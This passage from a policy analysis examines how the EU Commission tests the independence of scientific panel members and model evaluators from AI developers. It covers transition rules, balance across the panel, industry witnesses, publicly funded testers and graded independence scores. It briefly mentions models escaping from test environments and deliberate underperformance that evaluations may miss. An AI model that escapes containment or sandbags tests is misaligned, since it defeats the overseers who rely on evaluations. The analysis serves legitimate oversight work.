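The transition until August 2028 is the weakest part of the proposal, because it would allow someone to leave OpenAI on a Friday and start testing OpenAI's model for the Commission the following Monday. The institute defended the transition by arguing that there are too few qualified evaluators and that industry staff need a way into the profession. But in the D & A Pharma case, the Court of Justice held that an EU body may not adopt weak restrictions just to have more experts available, so OpenAI or its rivals could challenge the test results.

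The timetable would also fit poorly with the panel's terms. The current term ends around the beginning of June 2028, two months before the stricter phase would start. If the Commission appointed the next members on time, they would also enter under the lenient rules, and the stricter ones would not apply to a full panel until 2030.

The Commission adopted a milder test on 20 July 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires it to consider whether an expert it appoints as an evaluator shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these factors automatically excludes an expert. The final text requires a declaration of interests, which the institute had complained was missing from the draft, but does not restrict later jobs.

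The regulation also lets a provider object to the experts who will test its model, which the panel's rules do not. However, the Commission may remove an expert because of an objection only if the provider "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. The Court of Justice asks only whether there is a legitimate doubt about impartiality. A provider could therefore fail to have an expert removed and later win in court on the same facts.

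### Balance across the group

Zenner would judge the panel as a whole and accept some members' ties to industry if enough others have none. He still wants the Commission to consider conflicts of interest carefully.

Zenner's approach would enlarge the pool more than any other change to the membership rules. It would admit people who are testing a model under a personal contract with its developer, whom the call excludes even though they have the most recent experience available.

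There is a reasonable argument that industry ties matter less in a group, because colleagues can question a member's judgement and ties to rival companies can offset each other. If one member has a grant from OpenAI and another has one from Anthropic, neither is likely to let the other excuse their own funder's failings. The argument fails when a question affects all developers alike. If the panel advises on how much external testing the AI Office should demand, both grants could bias their recipients in the same direction.

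A balanced panel can also produce unbalanced groups of three, which do most of its work. If the Commission drew three members by lot, the group would include at least one of the 12 members with a documented link to a developer about half the time. For a task that needed hands-on experience with frontier models, the Commission would have to choose from about 12 known testers, nine of whom have a link. Those 12 testers can form 220 groups of three. Only one group has no linked member, and 192 have a majority of linked members.

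The Commission does not choose experts by lot, so it could apply Zenner's idea to each group, for example by requiring a rapporteur without ties to any developer but allowing contributors who have them. The three testers without known ties could then lead three tasks at once, whereas they could staff only one if every seat had to go to someone without ties.

Under both the Act and the D & A Pharma judgment, independence is assessed for each expert individually, so the other 59 members cannot make up for one who is not independent. Zenner's approach therefore works best for advice on general methods, such as benchmark design, where the panel is not judging a particular company. For an alert about a named model, the Commission would still have to examine each expert's ties to the model's developer and its rivals.

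### Industry experts as witnesses

The Commission could also keep company staff off the panel but still consult them through two existing channels, the panel's hearings and the advisory forum. ICCL suggested something similar when it proposed moving experts with conflicts of interest to the forum.

Current employees of OpenAI or Google could take part in the panel's thematic hearings, which Article 7(5) of its implementing regulation allows. They would not need to pass an independence test, because their employers would be known and the European Commission would have to publish the list of participants and the hearing's conclusions.

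Suppose the panel wanted to judge whether a company had listed every case in which its models escaped from a test environment. It could ask engineers from several developers which records they normally keep of such environments. If most of them kept network logs and the company had not mentioned any, the panel could suggest that the AI Office ask the company about its logs. An academic without experience of frontier development might not have thought to ask for them.

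But a company witness is likely to give answers the company's lawyers have approved. Companies are also unlikely to discuss security weaknesses at a hearing whose conclusions become public. Panel members also need enough expertise to notice an evasive answer and follow it up. Hearings can therefore supplement the experience of members like Hilton or Wijk, but are a poor substitute for it.

The advisory forum is much larger. According to the European Commission, it has 174 members from civil society, academia and industry, who serve two-year terms. The Commission chose them from more than 700 applicants. The EU's cybersecurity agency, its fundamental rights agency and three standards bodies have permanent seats. The fundamental rights agency announced the forum's first meeting for 19 June 2026 (FRA, 2026). The forum gives opinions when the Commission or the European Artificial Intelligence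 Board asks for them.

Civil society groups worry about who will dominate the advisory forum. In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), ECNL, a civil liberties non-profit, counted 36 members from organisations registered as non-profits, about a fifth of the total. It asked whether the forum would become another lobbying avenue for AI businesses. An ECNL staff member has a seat, so ECNL knows the forum but also has an interest in its balance. The figure does not give industry's share, because the remaining four-fifths includes universities, small firms and large companies.

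ECNL also complained that the selection ended nine months after applications closed, so the forum missed consultations in the first half of 2026.

The forum's remit limits its usefulness to the panel more than its membership does. The forum advises on the whole Act, including technical standards, but has no part in qualified alerts or in reading company documents. A Google engineer on the forum can argue that a testing requirement is impractical, but the forum will not ask her to assess whether Anthropic's incident report is complete.

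The AI Office has also consulted industry and other experts through an Expert Forum on Frontier AI, which first met in April 2026. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026) presents the views of more than 100 experts from the forum on Europe's competitiveness, sovereignty and security. The AI Office can therefore quickly assemble a large group outside the panel's rules, though advising on industrial strategy requires much less trust than judging a company's evidence.

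### Public staff and publicly funded testers

The panel's ties to industry would matter less if the Commission had more testers of its own. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can hire a capable team within about two years. Staff at the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre could do more of the testing, and the panel could review their methods and results.

The Commission has taken some steps in this direction. Its AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser and sought contractors to help monitor the systemic risks of general-purpose models, as Werner (2025) reported in *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*. The British institute has several times €9 million to spend every year, although the tender is only one part of the AI Office's resources.

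But its legal access to models is better than the British institute's. The evaluation regulation of July 2026 allows the Commission to demand a model's weights, access to the infrastructure it runs on, and any level of access the provider gives its own employees. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of what the testers do.

Uuk used METR's early evaluation of OpenAI's o3 to explain why this matters. METR reported that it had limited information about the model and that its method could not reliably detect deliberate underperformance. Public testers with employee-level access could look for such behaviour more thoroughly.

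Some proposals would place the testers inside the companies. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (2026) mentions a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams in frontier laboratories. The AI Office plans to hold an online workshop in January 2027 on a related idea, embedded evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for that workshop defines it as giving qualified outside evaluators employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

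Embedding publicly paid evaluators at AI developers could increase the number of independent experts over time, which most of the other approaches cannot do. An evaluator who spent a year inside two developers would learn much of what their staff know without owning shares in them or hoping for a promotion there, and could later join the panel.

She might also come to see things as the company does. Months of working alongside the same engineers can make their shortcuts seem normal, and she might want a job at the company afterwards. The European Commission lists cooling-off periods and rotating individual evaluators among the safeguards that the workshop may discuss. It has also asked what evaluators should be free to publish, and on what grounds a company could delay or redact their reports. OpenAI's communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5, which shows why these questions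 need settling before evaluators start work inside a company.

Martino Lena argues that even with full access, the AI Office would still depend on providers' own ideas of what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. She proposes a public classification of these choices, so that companies would have to disclose them but could still make them as they wished. This would help university testers as much as public staff, because both could see where two companies had drawn different conclusions from similar tests.

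Pay remains the biggest practical obstacle. A public team that recruits from the companies, as the British institute does, also brings back the question of whether former employees are independent. The Future of Life Institute wants the Commission to expand the supply of expertise by training evaluators, funding independent testing organisations and keeping a public register of those who have worked with the AI Office.

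Public money can make experts dependent on the Commission. A contractor who needs the next tender may hesitate to tell officials that they have overlooked a risk. The evaluation regulation lists previous appointments as a Commission evaluator among the factors officials must consider when assessing an expert's independence, but does not specify whether such appointments count for or against the expert.

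### A score in place of a yes-or-no test

The AI Office is developing a graded test for a related group, the external evaluators that providers hire. The test is needed because of the code of practice for general-purpose models, whose *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Companies that sign the code must have qualified independent external evaluators assess these models, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025).

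The code exempts a company from using external evaluators if it has shown that its model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators must have relevant expertise and follow strict rules on security and confidentiality. The company must give them adequate access, for example to the model's written reasoning and to a version with the fewest safeguards.

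In June 2026 the AI Office invited applications for a workshop on what "qualified" and "independent" should mean. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), applicants needed experience in evaluating general-purpose models and their systemic risks, a strong publication record on the governance of such evaluations, or both. The AI Office selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them took part online on 15 July.

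The AI Office proposed scoring evaluators on both qualification and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published with a report on the workshop on 21 October, describes the aims. Evaluators should know the field of the risk in question, have the skills to test models for it, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

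A company can have any one of these three kinds of influence over an evaluator without the others. It has managerial influence if it appoints someone to the evaluator's board, financial influence if it supplies half the evaluator's income, and operational influence if the evaluator needs its free computing credit for daily work, even if no money changes hands.

Participants mostly welcomed the proposal but raised questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and proposed criteria for scoring financial and management independence. These criteria needed attention because a provider normally pays the evaluator it hires. A rule against any financial tie would exclude almost every evaluator, so the score has to distinguish a fee that an evaluator could do without from one that keeps it in business. The AI Office responded at the workshop and in the written report, and described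 its answers as current views that could change as the field develops.

A graded score for independence also suits the code better than a strict ban because a ban could lead to less external testing. If the AI Office's standard were so strict that few organisations met it, companies could more easily claim that they had looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. With a score, the AI Office could accept an evaluator with modest ties, give its findings less weight, and still expect the company to look for a better one.

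The same approach could help the panel. The table compares the two tests with the one for experts the Commission appoints to evaluate models.

| Point of comparison | Panel member | Evaluator a provider hires | Evaluator the Commission appoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Commission | Provider | Commission |
| Independent of whom | Every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models | The provider that hires the evaluator | Every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models |
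| Management ties | A current job is a bar; other roles go in the declaration | Part of the score | Officials weigh shared governance, managers and staff |
| Financial ties | A personal contract can be a bar; shares above the threshold and grants go in the declaration | Part of the score | Officials weigh shared ownership, resources and contracts over at least 12 months |
| Expertise | At least one of eight areas, plus scientific impact | Knowledge of the risk and evaluation skills, as part of the score | Same conditions as for the panel |
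| Result | Appointment, with or without restrictions, or refusal | A score | Appointment or refusal |

The score measures how much someone depends on a company better than the ban does. The panel's ban does not cover a researcher whose employer earns 40% of its income from OpenAI, and officials have no published criteria for deciding how much that income matters. A score for financial independence would give her employer a lower mark. A professor with a EUR 500 contract for a talk at a small AI firm breaks the call's rule, but a contract that small would hardly affect a sensible score.

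The panel's test covers ties to competitors better than the score does. As the AI Office describes it, the score concerns the influence of the provider whose model is being evaluated, so an organisation that depends on Anthropic could score well when it tests an OpenAI model. The D & A Pharma case was about this kind of tie. The panel's declarations are also public, whereas the AI Office is still asking whether embedded evaluators should have public grades and who should award them.

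If a points system adds skill and independence into one total, an evaluator with brilliant engineers could make up for heavy reliance on the company it tests. A minimum score for each criterion would prevent this. The weights are also hard to justify with evidence, because nobody has measured how much an evaluator's findings change when a given share of its income comes from the company it tests. The AI Office also drew on experienced evaluators to help design a system that may later grade their own organisations. It needed their knowledge, but it should expect them to prefer criteria they already meet.

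The Act requires independence, so the AI Office could not replace the panel's test with a score that let expertise make up for a lack of independence. It could use a score to help decide whether to restrict an expert's work or refuse her. A member whose employer depended heavily on OpenAI might then stay off OpenAI's files but still work on general methods, and two members with similar ties would be more likely to be treated the same way.

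So far the AI Office has kept the systems separate. It said in its invitation that the workshop would not cover the requirements for panel members or for experts the Commission appoints itself. Some difference makes sense, since a panel member advises the regulator and an external evaluator works for the company. But the Commission can appoint panel members directly as its own evaluators, and some members have worked for organisations that providers hire, so one researcher could face all three tests in the same year.

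Different results would be awkward for the Commission in court. Suppose the AI Office gave a testing organisation a low score for financial independence from a company, and one of the organisation's employees then served as rapporteur on an alert about that company's model. The company's lawyers could quote the AI Office's assessment to argue that the rapporteur was biased.
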